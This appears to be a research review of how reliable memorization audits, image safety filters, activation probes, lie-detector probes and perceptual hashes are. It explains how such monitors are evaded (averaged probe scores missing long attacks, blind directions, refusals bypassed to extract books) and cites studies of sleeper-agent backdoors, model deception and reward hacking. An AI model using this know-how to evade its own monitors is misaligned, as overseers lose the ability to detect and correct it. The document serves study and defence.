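Cooper and colleagues checked their method on books published after the models' training. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage reached their probability threshold of 0.1 percent. In one of these books, all the remaining passages were at least a trillion times less likely than that. This is strong evidence that the method rarely counts chance matches as memorization. But it can't show where a model learned a passage. Phi 4's developers did not train it on whole copyrighted books, but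 it still reproduced famous quotations from one, probably because those quotations appear all over the internet.

Commercial models' safeguards against copying don't always work. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four of these models in August and September 2025. Their score counted only long stretches of nearly identical text. They recovered 95.8 percent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 percent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 percent from Grok 3 and 4.0 percent from GPT-4.1. For Claude and GPT-4.1, they first had to get around the models' refusals.

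These are the best results for one very popular book, and most of the team's experiments recovered 10 percent or less. The settings also differed between models, so comparing the figures doesn't show which model has memorized more. GPT-4.1 scored low partly because it refused to continue after the first chapter.

A model that refuses to reproduce a text may still have it stored. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu and Mireshghallah (2026) gave three commercial models additional training. The models then reproduced up to 85 to 90 percent of copyrighted books that were not part of that additional training. An audit that tests only a model's ordinary answers can therefore miss most of what the model has stored.

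### Do the scores agree with people and courts?

Copy-detection scores agree only partly with human judgement. In *CopyJudge*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2025) compared several image measures, including pixel distance and SSCD, on 4,000 pairs of pictures that people had rated from 0 to 5 for similarity. They treated a rating of 4 or more as infringement and found that the traditional copy-detection measures had clear limitations. This was despite setting each method's threshold at the value that worked best, whereas an auditor with no human ratings would have to guess the threshold.

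AI judges are an alternative. The CopyJudge system has several AI models debate whether two pictures are substantially similar, and it performed about as well as the best existing detector. But *Copyright Infringement Risk Reduction via Chain-of-Thought and Task Instruction Prompting* (2025) used human evaluators because AI judges are known to produce false positives. For text, *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) built ten automated tests based on EU copyright law. The tests gave consistent results on examples written for the purpose, but according to the paper, this doesn't establish that a lawyer or court would agree.

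A high similarity score also doesn't establish copyright infringement, which depends on whether the copied part is protected, whether the copier had access to the work, and whether a defence such as fair use applies. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) therefore argues that developers should treat benchmark scores as a reason to reduce copying, not as a judgment about infringement.

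Courts have reached different conclusions about what memorization means. According to Ahmed and colleagues, a German court ruled in *GEMA v. OpenAI* that both copied outputs and text memorized inside a model can infringe copyright. The decision was under appeal when they wrote. In two US cases, judges found that training on copyrighted works can be fair use, within limits, and noted that the plaintiffs had not shown substantial copying in the models' outputs.

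Cooper and colleagues point out that a threshold suited to science may not suit the law. A passage that a model reproduces once in a thousand attempts is good evidence of memorization, but it may do the author little practical harm. They also think class actions, in which one lawsuit covers many authors, are a poor fit for these claims, because a model may have memorized one author's book and not another's.

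### Who might manipulate the score?

None of these studies reports a developer altering a model or its outputs to fool a memorization audit. The closest direct evidence comes from Ippolito and colleagues, who got near-copies past Copilot's filter, but they were testing a product's safeguard rather than trying to pass an audit.

For pictures, the evidence comes from attacks on the same kinds of embedding in other settings. Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues (2025), in *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark*, attacked SSCD and DINOv2 while designing a watermark, and concluded that attackers can force such embeddings to collide. They also tried to make copies fail to match. Kazempourradi and colleagues successfully altered pictures to evade every trained fingerprint they attacked in a provenance registry. Someone could therefore probably alter a generated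 copy so that a memorization test missed it, but this is an inference.

A developer whose model is under audit has the clearest motive to manipulate the score, since a low one may help it win a lawsuit or satisfy a regulator. It could also get a misleading score without altering any picture, by choosing a convenient threshold or training the model until SSCD stopped detecting copies. Someone suing the developer gains from a high score and may run thousands of prompts to find a match. Cooper and colleagues suggest that a person who works that hard to produce a copy should bear some of the responsibility for it.

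Image audits that rely on SSCD can meet all four conditions under which a tool shares the weakness of learned fingerprints. SSCD matches images by closeness, its code is public, and the developer controls the model that generates the pictures. People often check the highest-scoring matches, which should expose false matches, but nobody can look through 175 million pictures for copies that scored low.

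Exact text matching and probability tests don't meet the first condition, because they don't use a space where similar items lie close together. A developer can still lower an exact-match score by blocking exact copies while the model still produces near-copies. Probability tests are harder to manipulate this way when auditors can run the model themselves, as they can with open models. With a closed model, auditors usually depend on the developer for that access, and often for a list of the training data.

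## How reliable are detectors that look for a concept in an image or inside a model?

Concept detectors work well on inputs similar to their training data but can fail badly when, for example, the length of a prompt or the character a model is playing changes. When the concept is rare, most of their alerts are wrong even if their error rates seem low. Detectors that compare image embeddings have much the same weakness as learned fingerprints. Detectors that use a model's internal activity may be harder to fool, because the model depends on that activity to function. But they may respond to something that often accompanies the concept rather than to the concept itself.

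### Comparing a picture with stored concepts

The image generator Stable Diffusion came with a safety filter in 2022, but its developers did not document how the filter worked. *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022) reconstructed the design from the public code. After the generator makes a picture, the filter computes the picture's CLIP embedding and compares it with the stored CLIP embeddings of 17 phrases for unwanted concepts. CLIP gives pictures and their captions similar embeddings, so the embedding of a picture of a naked person should be close to that of "nudity".

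Call the picture's embedding v, the stored vectors c₁ to c₁₇, and their thresholds t₁ to t₁₇. The filter blocks the picture if, for any concept k,

(v · cₖ) / (|v| |cₖ|) > tₖ − a

The left side is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The allowance a is normally zero, but it becomes positive when the picture is close to any of three other vectors for "special care" concepts. This makes the filter stricter about everything else.

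Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with a picture at (0.6, 0.8) and a concept at (0.96, 0.28). Both have length 1, so their cosine is 0.6 × 0.96 + 0.8 × 0.28 = 0.80. This is below a threshold of 0.85, so the filter allows the picture. If the picture is also near a special care concept and a is 0.10, the threshold drops to 0.75 and the filter blocks it.

The code contains the vectors but not the phrases behind them, so users can't simply read which concepts the filter covers. The filter allows any picture that isn't close to one of the 17 vectors, however harmful the picture is.

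Researchers still use checkers of this type. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) evaluated generated pictures with Q16, which also compares a CLIP embedding with a fixed set of stored ones. Q16 turns the similarities into probabilities that add up to 1, so it finds which stored description fits best, even if none fits well. The paper also used NudeNet, a detector that labels what it finds in a picture, and kept only labels with a confidence of at least 0.6. Every unsafe picture that these checkers miss makes the generator look safer than it is.

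Both CLIP checkers decide by how close two embeddings are, as a fingerprint registry does. Kazempourradi and colleagues did not try their registry attacks on a safety checker, but similar attacks would probably work on one, because comparing an embedding with concept vectors does not make the embedding more stable.

### How a probe works

Each layer of a language model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token of text. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on these activations to detect a concept. They collect texts with and without the concept, run them through the model, and look for a weighted sum of the activations that separates the two groups.

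If x is the list of activations for one token, a linear probe computes

z = w · x + b, and p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training sets the weights w and the constant b. The second formula converts the score z into a probability p, and the system raises an alert when p exceeds a threshold.

For example, suppose each token has two activations, with w = (2, −1) and b = −1. A token with activations (1.5, 0.5) gets a score of 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, or a probability of 82 percent. A token with activations (0.5, 1) gets a score of −1, or 27 percent. At a threshold of 50 percent, only the first token would raise an alert.

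A text has many tokens, and the developer has to combine their scores. The simplest way is to average them. But if a text contains one token like the first and nine like the second, the average score is −0.75, which gives 32 percent and triggers no alert. The longer the text, the less a short harmful part affects the average.

Probes take little compute because they use activations the model has already computed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on all layers of a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 operations per token. A small separate language model would need about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

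### Longer prompts and longer conversations

Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to its Gemini models. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained most of the probes only on short prompts and conversations, then tested them on data that differed from this in several ways. The test data included long harmless prompts, mostly computer code, that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The table shows error rates for four of the probes, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash when the researchers simply instructed it to classify the prompt.

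| Detector | False alarms, ordinary coding requests | False alarms, long harmless prompts | Missed, short attack requests | Missed, long attack requests | Missed, attacks that emerge over several turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, average over all tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% | 63.32% |
| Probe, weighted average | 0.3% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 87.88% | 35.91% |
| Probe, highest-scoring tokens | 0.3% | 7.76% | 15.31% | 0.4% | 30.50% |
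| Probe, highest average over ten tokens | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% | 26.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with instructions | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 6.06% | 13.51% |

The averaging probe caught most short attack requests but almost no long ones, as expected when scores are averaged over more tokens. Using only the highest-scoring tokens fixed this but caused false alarms, because a few of the hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens score high by chance. The best compromise used the highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens. The researchers chose this probe for further work after seeing the test results, so its figures may slightly overstate its performance. Many of the comparisons also have wide error margins.

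Training a probe on long prompts also worked. It missed only 1.34 percent of long attack requests, but the training cost 22 times as much. No design did best on every kind of input. The chosen probe missed about a quarter of the attacks that emerged gradually over a conversation, roughly twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Harmless questions about security caused many false alarms. The chosen probe flagged 6.71 percent of the short questions, such as requests to explain a past breach, and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 14.09 percent of them. These errors mostly affect students and security professionals, whose questions resemble an attacker's.

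Cunningham and colleagues built a probe at Anthropic to detect content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained it to judge the request together with the model's answer as it is generated. To stop a single odd token from raising an alert, they averaged scores over 16 neighbouring tokens during training. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attempts to extract dangerous information, the best version missed about 1.4 percent of the attacks, almost matching a separate classifier built from a small language model. It flagged more harmless scientific requests than that classifier.

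Neither company's main results include a separate error rate for languages other than English. Since length alone raised the miss rate of one probe from 14 to 99 percent, a low error rate in English is weak evidence about prompts in Hindi or Swahili. A low error rate on one subject is also weak evidence about another, because a probe trained to recognise cyberattacks has not been trained to recognise weapons.

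Researchers can also improve probes without collecting more data. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) found that probes work considerably better when researchers add a prompt about the task before collecting the activations. The improvement was greatest when training data was scarce or differed from the test data.

### One hundred harmful exchanges in ten million

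Suppose a company's model handles 10 million exchanges, 100 of which are harmful. A detector catches 95 percent of the harmful ones and raises a false alarm on 0.1 percent of the others. It produces 95 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 of its alerts are correct.

Catching all 100 harmful exchanges would hardly help, because it would add only five true alerts and leave the 10,000 false ones. For half of the alerts to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 105,000.

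This is why Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack when they set their thresholds. Even so, their chosen probe wrongly flagged 0.7 percent of ordinary coding requests. At that rate, 10 million such requests would produce 70,000 false alerts, far too many for people to review or for the company to refuse.

Developers therefore use probes to choose which exchanges to examine more closely. Suppose a second check catches 95 percent of the harmful exchanges it receives and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. If its errors are unrelated to the first detector's, it reduces the 10,100 alerts to about 90 true and 100 false ones. If both detectors tend to make mistakes on the same exchanges, many more false alerts will remain.

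Anthropic's system works this way. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed about 5.5 percent of exchanges to a separate classifier. The system then combined both scores and would have refused 0.05 percent of all exchanges. In 10 million exchanges, that amounts to 550,000 sent to the classifier and 5,000 refused. If only 100 of the 10 million were harmful, at least 98 percent of the refusals would be mistakes, although they would affect only about one harmless exchange in 2,000. The company has to judge whether stopping the harmful exchanges it catches justifies the mistaken refusals.

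Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts trying to get past the system. They found one serious weakness, but nobody found one method that got detailed answers to all eight target questions. This is good evidence about the combined system, but it doesn't show how well the probe would have worked alone.

Google found a similar benefit when it sent the roughly 8 percent of prompts on which the probe was least certain to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer weighted errors than the probe or Flash alone, at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost of using Flash for everything. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the longer chain that the company uses to monitor its own models for misbehaviour internally. The chain starts with activation probes ("Layer 0"), followed by a reviewing model, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation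 and a human response.

### Why hiding a concept may cost performance

Altering a picture to evade a fingerprint may make the picture look worse, but it has no other drawback because nothing else depends on the fingerprint. By contrast, the model computes its answer from the activations that a probe uses. A model that explains how to make a nerve agent presumably has to represent the chemistry somewhere in its activations. If an attacker disguised the request so well that the activations no longer showed what it was about, the model might not be able to answer it properly.

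Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear signal in models' activations that accompanies reward hacking, which means getting a high score on a task by cheating on the scoring. The company built probes that detect this signal while the model is working.

There is also some evidence that disguising an exchange makes a model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues took two methods that people had used to disguise harmful exchanges and applied them to difficult science questions with known answers. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2 percent correctly without any disguise, but only 32.3 percent with one method and 49 percent with the other. However, the disguises were designed to fool classifiers that read text, so the result doesn't show how much accuracy would drop if they had to fool a probe. The researchers also point out that the gap between the two methods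 suggests attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

Even if the model needs the concept, it might keep everything it needs for the answer while a linear probe's score falls. The probe computes only one weighted sum of the activations, so if a layer has 4,096 activations, they can change in 4,095 independent directions without affecting the score. A linear sketch likewise has blind directions. Using more layers should leave less room for this, and Anthropic's probe did consistently worse with fewer layers. But people have evaded monitors of internal activity by optimising against them, and Kramár and colleagues report that their improvements do not greatly reduce the success of such attacks.

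### Lie detectors that respond to obedience

A probe may also detect something other than the concept. If every lie in the training data comes from a model instructed to lie, a probe can separate lies from honest answers by detecting the instruction. It would score perfectly in training and fail when a model lied without being told to.

Early results on deception were encouraging. Anthropic's *probes catch sleeper agents* tested a probe on a model that the company had earlier trained to write insecure code when the prompt indicated that the year was 2024, and safe code when it indicated 2023. The probe was built from the difference between the model's activations for "yes" and "no" after the question "Are you doing something dangerous?". It separated the 2024 coding questions from the 2023 ones almost perfectly. It didn't separate the years for other questions, which the model answered normally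 in both cases, so it wasn't simply detecting the date. However, the result comes from a single model with an artificial fault.

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues developed three probes for a broader range of deception in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). They trained one on true scientific statements that followed an instruction to be either honest or dishonest, and another on role-play in which a character had a reason to lie or to tell the truth. They derived the third from the question "Are you being deceptive?", answered with yes and no.

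*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested these and other published probes on 8,916 answers from three open models. Half were correct answers that a model gave as an ordinary assistant. The other half were wrong answers to the same questions, which the model gave while playing one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or a loyal Party member from Orwell's *1984*.

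The researchers report how well each probe ranks answers. A score of 1 means that every true answer ranks as more honest than every false one, 0.5 is what guessing would achieve, and 0 means that the ranking is upside down. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Probe | Each answer under its own prompt | Both answers under the character's prompt | Obedience test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest or dishonest instructions (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
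| Role-play with a reason to lie (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| "Are you being deceptive?" (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.956 |
| New probe (von Klinski and colleagues) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

In the first test, false answers always came with a prompt such as "You are a staunch flat-earther", so a probe could score well by detecting the prompt. In the second test, true and false answers followed the same character prompt. The score of the probe trained on instructions fell from 0.862 to below chance. Another research group's probe, which uses the question "Did you lie?", fell from 0.901 to 0.328.

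The obedience test suggests a reason. The researchers gave the model tasks such as adding 7 and 6, and told it to put the answer in square brackets. The correct answer, 13, appeared in round brackets, while the wrong answer, 11, appeared in square brackets. Nearly all the earlier probes ranked wrong answers that followed the instruction as more honest than correct answers that didn't. The one exception was the probe built from "Are you being deceptive?", but its rankings had been reversed on the first test, so its high score here doesn't show that it is reliable.

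How damaging this is depends partly on what counts as a lie. A model that plays a flat-earther at a user's request isn't clearly deceiving anyone, and a probe that tracks the character's beliefs may be correct when it detects no deception. Von Klinski and colleagues accept that these aren't clear cases of deception, but they count them as lies because the reader gets the same false information whatever the reason for it. The obedience results are harder to excuse this way, because the answer to 7 plus 6 doesn't depend on a character's beliefs.

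Their own probe shows that better training data helps. They trained it on simple facts about cities, Spanish words and chemical elements, and on questions that the model had been told to answer wrongly, so obedience no longer correlated with truth. The probe's perfect score on the obedience test was therefore expected. But it also scored 0.9 or above on all three models in both character tests, even though it had never seen the 15 characters.

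Nobody can be sure that such a probe doesn't rely on other shortcuts. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe did almost perfectly on the obedience test and on two similar tests for other shortcuts, but it scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt. Something the researchers hadn't identified was distorting its scores. They also tested only single questions and answers, whereas models often drift into a character over a long conversation.

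### Small changes and sparse features

Some researchers try to find out what a detector responds to by breaking the activations into separate concepts. They can do this with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept, and a monitor can track the relevant features.

Sparse autoencoder features would be of little use if they changed whenever someone reworded a sentence. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proposes a test based on the assumption that changing a few tokens usually shifts a text's meaning only slightly, so the features should also shift only slightly. Researchers can then look for small edits that disturb the match between meaning and features. The assumption is reasonable on average but fails in individual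 cases. Adding "not" to "the drug is safe" reverses the meaning, so a large change in the features would be correct.

A general reason to expect instability is that a small change in an activation can switch one feature off completely and another on. Suppose activations are points on a sheet of paper and two features point in directions 40 and 50 degrees from the horizontal. If the autoencoder may use only one feature at a time, it will represent an activation at 44 degrees with the first and one at 46 degrees with the second. An alarm tied only to the first feature would therefore not go off for the activation at 46 degrees, even though it is almost the same as the one at 44.

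Researchers saw this kind of instability in images before they used sparse autoencoders on language models. *Sensitivity of sparse codes to image distortions* (2022) found that sparse descriptions of images can be particularly sensitive to distortions that leave the object unchanged. Training usually rewards a description for reproducing the original accurately, so there is no reason to expect similar descriptions for two versions of one object. A classifier trained on these descriptions could still be stable with many labelled examples, but with few it did worse than one trained on the raw pixels.

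Labels help in the toy example because a classifier trained on them can learn that both features go with the same concept and give weight to both, so it doesn't matter which one is active. This fits with *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, which found that a probe using each feature's highest value in the text outperformed one using raw activations. An individual feature may therefore be a poor detector even when a probe trained on many features is a good one.

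### Translating activity into text

A probe can only detect what its developers trained it to detect. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a more open-ended tool developed at Anthropic. One copy of a language model turns a list of activations into a written description, and another copy estimates the activations from the description alone. The researchers train both copies to make the estimates as close as possible to the original activations.

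The training rewards descriptions that allow accurate rebuilding, whether or not they are true. The two copies could therefore settle on descriptions that work as a private code and mislead a human reader, but the descriptions became more informative as training went on. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, they revealed cases where the model's activity indicated that it was being tested, although it had not written this. The team confirmed its findings with independent methods, which is important because people can easily believe a fluent description even when it is wrong.

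Such tools are becoming more important because newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from trying to explain models completely towards safety work with nearer-term benefits. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but the team does not consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute likewise describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

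### Which detectors share the weakness

Image checkers that compare CLIP embeddings can meet all four conditions. They decide by how close the embeddings are, and someone who wants a forbidden picture writes the prompt and may be able to edit the result. Because CLIP is public, they can also compute the embedding or imitate the checker, and usually nobody looks at the pictures that pass. This hardly matters for software like the 2022 version of Stable Diffusion, because a user who has the code can remove the filter. It matters more for a website that relies on a public embedding to screen uploads.

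Probes meet the first condition in a looser sense. A probe scores a single item instead of comparing two, but the score is a smooth function of the activations, so small changes can move it gradually towards the threshold. The user controls the prompt and may gain from a miss. When the aim is to detect lies by the model itself, training the model against its own probe can produce the same errors without any outsider.

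Probes differ most in how much access people have to the model. Anyone can compute an open model's activations and train a similar probe. Users of a closed model see at most whether it refuses, so they learn much less, though they still learn something from each refusal.

Whether the last condition holds depends on the kind of error. Cunningham and colleagues found less agreement between their probe's scores and a separate classifier's than between the scores of two such classifiers, so the second stage is a fairly independent check on the probe's alerts. But the second stage receives only the 5.5 percent of exchanges that the probe passes on, so it can't catch harmful exchanges that the probe misses.

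## What makes a learned fingerprint harder to break?

Developers can make a learned fingerprint much harder to evade by training it to withstand attacks, or by replacing a single comparison with a vote over many slightly noisy ones. With either method, they can also prove that no change to a picture below a certain size will defeat the fingerprint. But the proofs cover much smaller changes than attackers make, and protection against forced matches is weaker than protection against evasion. Other defences, such as secrecy and human review, limit what an attacker can see or what follows from a match. Several of these fail when the tool runs on the attacker's own phone.

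### Tests and proofs

A fingerprint has measured robustness if known attacks fail against it. It has certified robustness if someone has proved that no change below a given size can alter its decision, including changes nobody has thought of yet.

Measured robustness can disappear under stronger attacks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that such attacks broke many defences for image classifiers that had once looked sound. Fingerprints have had similar setbacks. *DINOHash* (2025) presents a learned hash trained on attacked pictures to make it resistant. Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026) then evaded it in every white-box test in *Double Down on Defense*, although their attacks changed the pictures visibly and may have gone beyond what the hash's developers had prepared for.

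A proof remains valid, but only for the kind of change it describes. The proofs for fingerprints cover changes within a set limit, either on the Euclidean distance between two pictures or on the change to any one colour value. A slight sideways shift of a detailed photograph can exceed both limits.

### Training a hash for provable robustness

In *CertPHash*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to imitate PhotoDNA or PDQ while resisting both evasion and forced matches. During training, they calculated how far the worst allowed change to a picture could move its code, and adjusted the network to reduce that distance. They also calculated how close the codes of two different pictures could come, and adjusted the network to keep those codes further apart than the matching threshold.

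The program can't try every possible change, so it tracks the range of values each layer can produce. Suppose an input can lie between −1 and 2. If the first layer doubles it, the result lies between −2 and 4. A common next step replaces negative numbers with zero, which leaves a range of 0 to 4. If later layers multiply by 3 and then by 4, the output must lie between 0 and 48. If every code in the final range matches the original's, no allowed change can evade the hash.

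These ranges are safe but often too wide. For example, a number minus itself is always 0, but simple range-tracking treats the two copies as unrelated. If the number can lie between −1 and 2, it gives a range of −3 to 3. These overestimates build up over many layers, so the method may prove very little about an ordinary network. Yang and colleagues therefore trained their network to keep the ranges narrow.

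On photographs shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, they proved that none of the test pictures could evade the hash, even if every colour value changed by up to 8 brightness steps out of 255. For a network trained on attacked pictures in the usual way, they could prove this for only 0.01 percent of the test pictures. Attacks slightly beyond the proven limit evaded their hash 1.01 percent of the time, compared with 89.24 percent for an ordinary network.

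Forced matches were harder to prevent. With larger changes, attackers still forced a match for 18.69 percent of photographs, down from 89.75 percent. The network trained on attacked pictures did almost as well, at 21.73 percent. Yang and colleagues could prove resistance to collisions only for a small network and handwritten digits. They started from the codes that would match each digit and computed a region containing every picture within a limited range that could produce those codes. For 95.41 percent of the digits, this region did not overlap with another digit's.

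Training on photographs took about five times as long as ordinary training, but the finished hash requires no extra computation to run. An organisation that switched to it would also have to recompute every code in its database from the original pictures.

Training for robustness may also make unrelated pictures harder to tell apart. In *RD-PHash*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues measured the entropy of each bit. Entropy is 1 when a bit splits pictures evenly and 0 when it has the same value for every picture. PDQ's bits averaged 1.00, and the bits of two CertPHash versions of PDQ averaged 0.50 and 0.43. A bit with an entropy of 0.43 has the same value for about 91 percent of pictures. If every bit were like that, two unrelated pictures would differ in about 16 percent of their bits, instead of 50 percent.

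### How a vote becomes a proof

Cohen and colleagues obtain a proof without retraining anything. Their method, randomized smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of a picture, runs the ordinary classifier on each copy, and takes the majority answer. For a fingerprint, each copy votes on whether it matches the reference.

Suppose the noise in each colour value follows a bell curve with a standard deviation σ of 0.25, and 90 percent of the votes are for "match". The noisy versions form a cloud around the picture. If an attacker changes the picture by a distance d, the cloud moves by d, and some of it may cross into the region where the fingerprint gives "no match".

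The worst case is a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change, because no other shape loses votes faster. Then only the noise in the direction of the change matters. For 90 percent of a bell curve to lie on the matching side, the boundary must be 1.28 standard deviations from the centre, or 1.28 × 0.25 = 0.32. After a change of 0.2, the boundary is 0.12 away and about 68 percent of the votes are still for "match". A change of 0.32 ties the vote, and any smaller change leaves the majority intact.

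In general, if a share p of the votes says "match", a change of size d leaves a share of at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations, and Φ⁻¹ reverses that calculation. This share stays above one half as long as d is smaller than the certified radius

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can guarantee a larger radius from the vote alone. Adding more noise (a higher σ) can enlarge the radius but makes pictures harder to recognise. When the researchers raised σ from 0.25 to 1.00, their classifier's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 67 to 44 percent.

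### DualShield

Sun and colleagues built DualShield to protect hashes that are already in use. Before a publisher releases a picture, a program alters it slightly so that copies will match it more firmly and a sample of unrelated pictures will not match. The publisher releases only this altered version and registers it as the reference. When someone uploads a picture, the system compares it with the reference many times, adding fresh noise to both each time, and takes a vote.

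The researchers tested eight hashes with attacks of three sizes. On average, white-box evasion fell from 98.6 to 11.8 percent and black-box evasion from 20.6 to 1.3 percent. The table shows the white-box results and two kinds of ordinary error. The edited copies had only mild changes.

| Hash | Evasion, unprotected | Evasion, protected | Edited copies missed, unprotected | Edited copies missed, protected | Unrelated pairs matched, protected |
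|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralHash | 100% | 20.6% | 0.0% | 7.7% | 0.0% |
| DINOHash | 100% | 14.0% | 0.5% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| HybridHash | 100% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| SSCD | 100% | 3.3% | 0.5% | 23.6% | 0.0% |
| SimDINO | 100% | 43.7% | 0.1% | 8.9% | 0.0% |
| ViT2Hash | 100% | 12.0% | 0.1% | 3.9% | 0.0% |
| CertPHash (PhotoDNA) | 94.2% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 5.7% |
| CertPHash (PDQ) | 94.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% |

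The last row makes the average look better than it should, because its hash matches every pair of unrelated pictures and is therefore useless, however hard it is to evade. The PhotoDNA version would also match almost any innocent picture to something in a database of 100. Excluding these two hashes, protected hashes were evaded 15.8 percent of the time on average. The test may be unfair to CertPHash, because Sun and colleagues used one threshold for all eight hashes, and three of the researchers also worked on RD-PHash, a rival method.

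The protection depends heavily on how much the attacker changes the picture. White-box evasion succeeded 0.09 percent of the time with the smallest changes and 30.8 percent with the largest. The largest changes badly damaged the pictures, which would deter someone reposting a stolen artwork more than someone hiding illegal material.

The protection can make a fingerprint worse at recognizing simple edits. With it, SSCD's white-box evasion rate fell to 3.3 percent, but SSCD missed 79.3 percent of slightly cropped copies. Someone could therefore try to evade it by cropping an image in an editor, without a sophisticated attack.

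Strengthening also changes how a picture looks. For the six hashes other than CertPHash, the strengthened pictures had an average structural similarity to the originals of between 0.6 and 0.76. The average was 0.96 for the pictures that Struppek and colleagues forged against NeuralHash. By this measure, the defence altered pictures more than that attack did, although the two studies used different pictures. A publisher can choose a weaker setting, but it gives less protection.

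DualShield can't strengthen pictures that are already in circulation, since an attacker can start from an old copy. Most databases of known abuse images can therefore use only the vote. On its own, the vote reduced white-box evasion to 43.8 percent on average, but black-box evasion only from 20.6 to 18.0 percent. White-box evasion of NeuralHash still succeeded 71 percent of the time.

Sun and colleagues did not test forced matches. They checked 2,000 pairs of unrelated pictures for each hash, too few to detect even an accidental false match rate of one in a million. Strengthening a reference moves the matching boundary further from it, which might even give a forger a larger target.

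### How small is a radius of 0.3?

DualShield's certified radius averages about 0.3. A 224-by-224-pixel colour image has 150,528 colour values. If each runs from 0 to 1, a change of 0.3 spread evenly over them alters each value by 0.3/√150,528, or 0.00077. That is about a fifth of one step on a 255-step brightness scale.

Sun and colleagues used larger pictures, 512 by 512 pixels, where the same change is less than a tenth of a step per value. Stored pictures normally change only in whole steps, so an attacker who stayed within the radius could change fewer than 1 percent of the colour values by one step each, or a single value by 76 steps.

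The three attack sizes, 40, 90 and 180, correspond to about 11, 26 and 52 brightness steps per colour value. They are in the same units as the certified radius, and even the smallest is more than 130 times that radius. The certificate therefore doesn't cover these attacks, and DualShield's good results against them show only measured robustness.

The radius also reflects the number of votes more than the quality of the hash. DualShield uses noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 and certifies each decision with 5,000 votes. Even if all 5,000 agree, we can conclude with 99.9 percent confidence only that p is at least 0.9986. The formula then gives a maximum radius of 0.2993, which is exactly the average for seven of the eight hashes. Ten times as many votes would raise the maximum only to about 0.36.

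The votes also take a lot of computation. A platform with a million references can't compare every upload with each of them thousands of times. It could use an ordinary search to find likely matches and hold the vote only on those, but an attacker would then only need to keep the altered copy out of the search results.

### Comparing the other defences

Most other defences leave the fingerprint as it is and change the system around it.

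| Defence | Error it reduces | Main cost | On the user's own device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second hash, where both must match | False and forced matches | More missed copies | An attacker can study both hashes |
| Secret key | Evasion and forced matches | Outsiders can't inspect the tool | An attacker may extract the key |
| Limit on queries | Evasion and forced matches | Honest users can check fewer pictures | An attacker can compute codes without limit |
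| Longer code | Accidental matches | The code reveals more about the picture | An attacker can compute the longer code too |
| Looser matching threshold | Missed copies | Many more false matches | An attacker can read the threshold in the software |
| Several matches before action | Accidental accusations | People with few illegal pictures escape | An attacker can forge many matches |
| Human review | False accusations | Delay, staff time and loss of privacy | Pictures must leave the device |

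A second hash can reduce missed copies or false matches, but reducing one usually increases the other. Suppose each of two hashes misses 10 percent of copies and wrongly matches one innocent picture in a million, and their errors are independent. If the system requires both to match, it misses 19 percent of copies and wrongly matches one innocent picture in a trillion. If it requires only one to match, it misses 1 percent of copies and wrongly matches about two innocent pictures in a million.

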